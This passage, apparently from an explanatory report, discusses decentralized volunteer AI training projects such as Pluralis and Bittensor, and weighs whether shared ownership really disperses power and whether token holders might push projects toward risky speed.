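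The Decentralization Research Center argues that alternatives to concentrated AI can be valuable without matching frontier models, which makes the case for volunteer training less dependent on optimistic forecasts of how large the runs could grow. A model two years behind the frontier could still give a school or a small government a choice of supplier. Openly released models from ordinary companies also provide that choice, but only while the companies keep releasing them.

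Whether shared ownership disperses power depends on how the network divides that ownership. Long wants it to be based on each participant's contribution to the training, and concedes that participants with more compute would have more influence. Under that rule, Pluralis could have held a majority of Pluralis-8B, since it may have supplied about 56% of the computing capacity. Large AI companies could also join such a network. Bittensor's planned voting system would similarly favor the largest token holders by giving them many of its seats.

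Long also expects cooperation to weaken the race that encourages AI companies to take risks. Bittensor gives some reason to doubt this. BlockEden.xyz linked the timetable for the proposed trillion-parameter run to an American regulator's review of an investment fund based on Bittensor's token, and warned that the engineering was much harder than the schedule implied. Token holders can press a project to move quickly, as shareholders can, and anonymous holders have less reason to fear blame if the model turns out to be unsafe.
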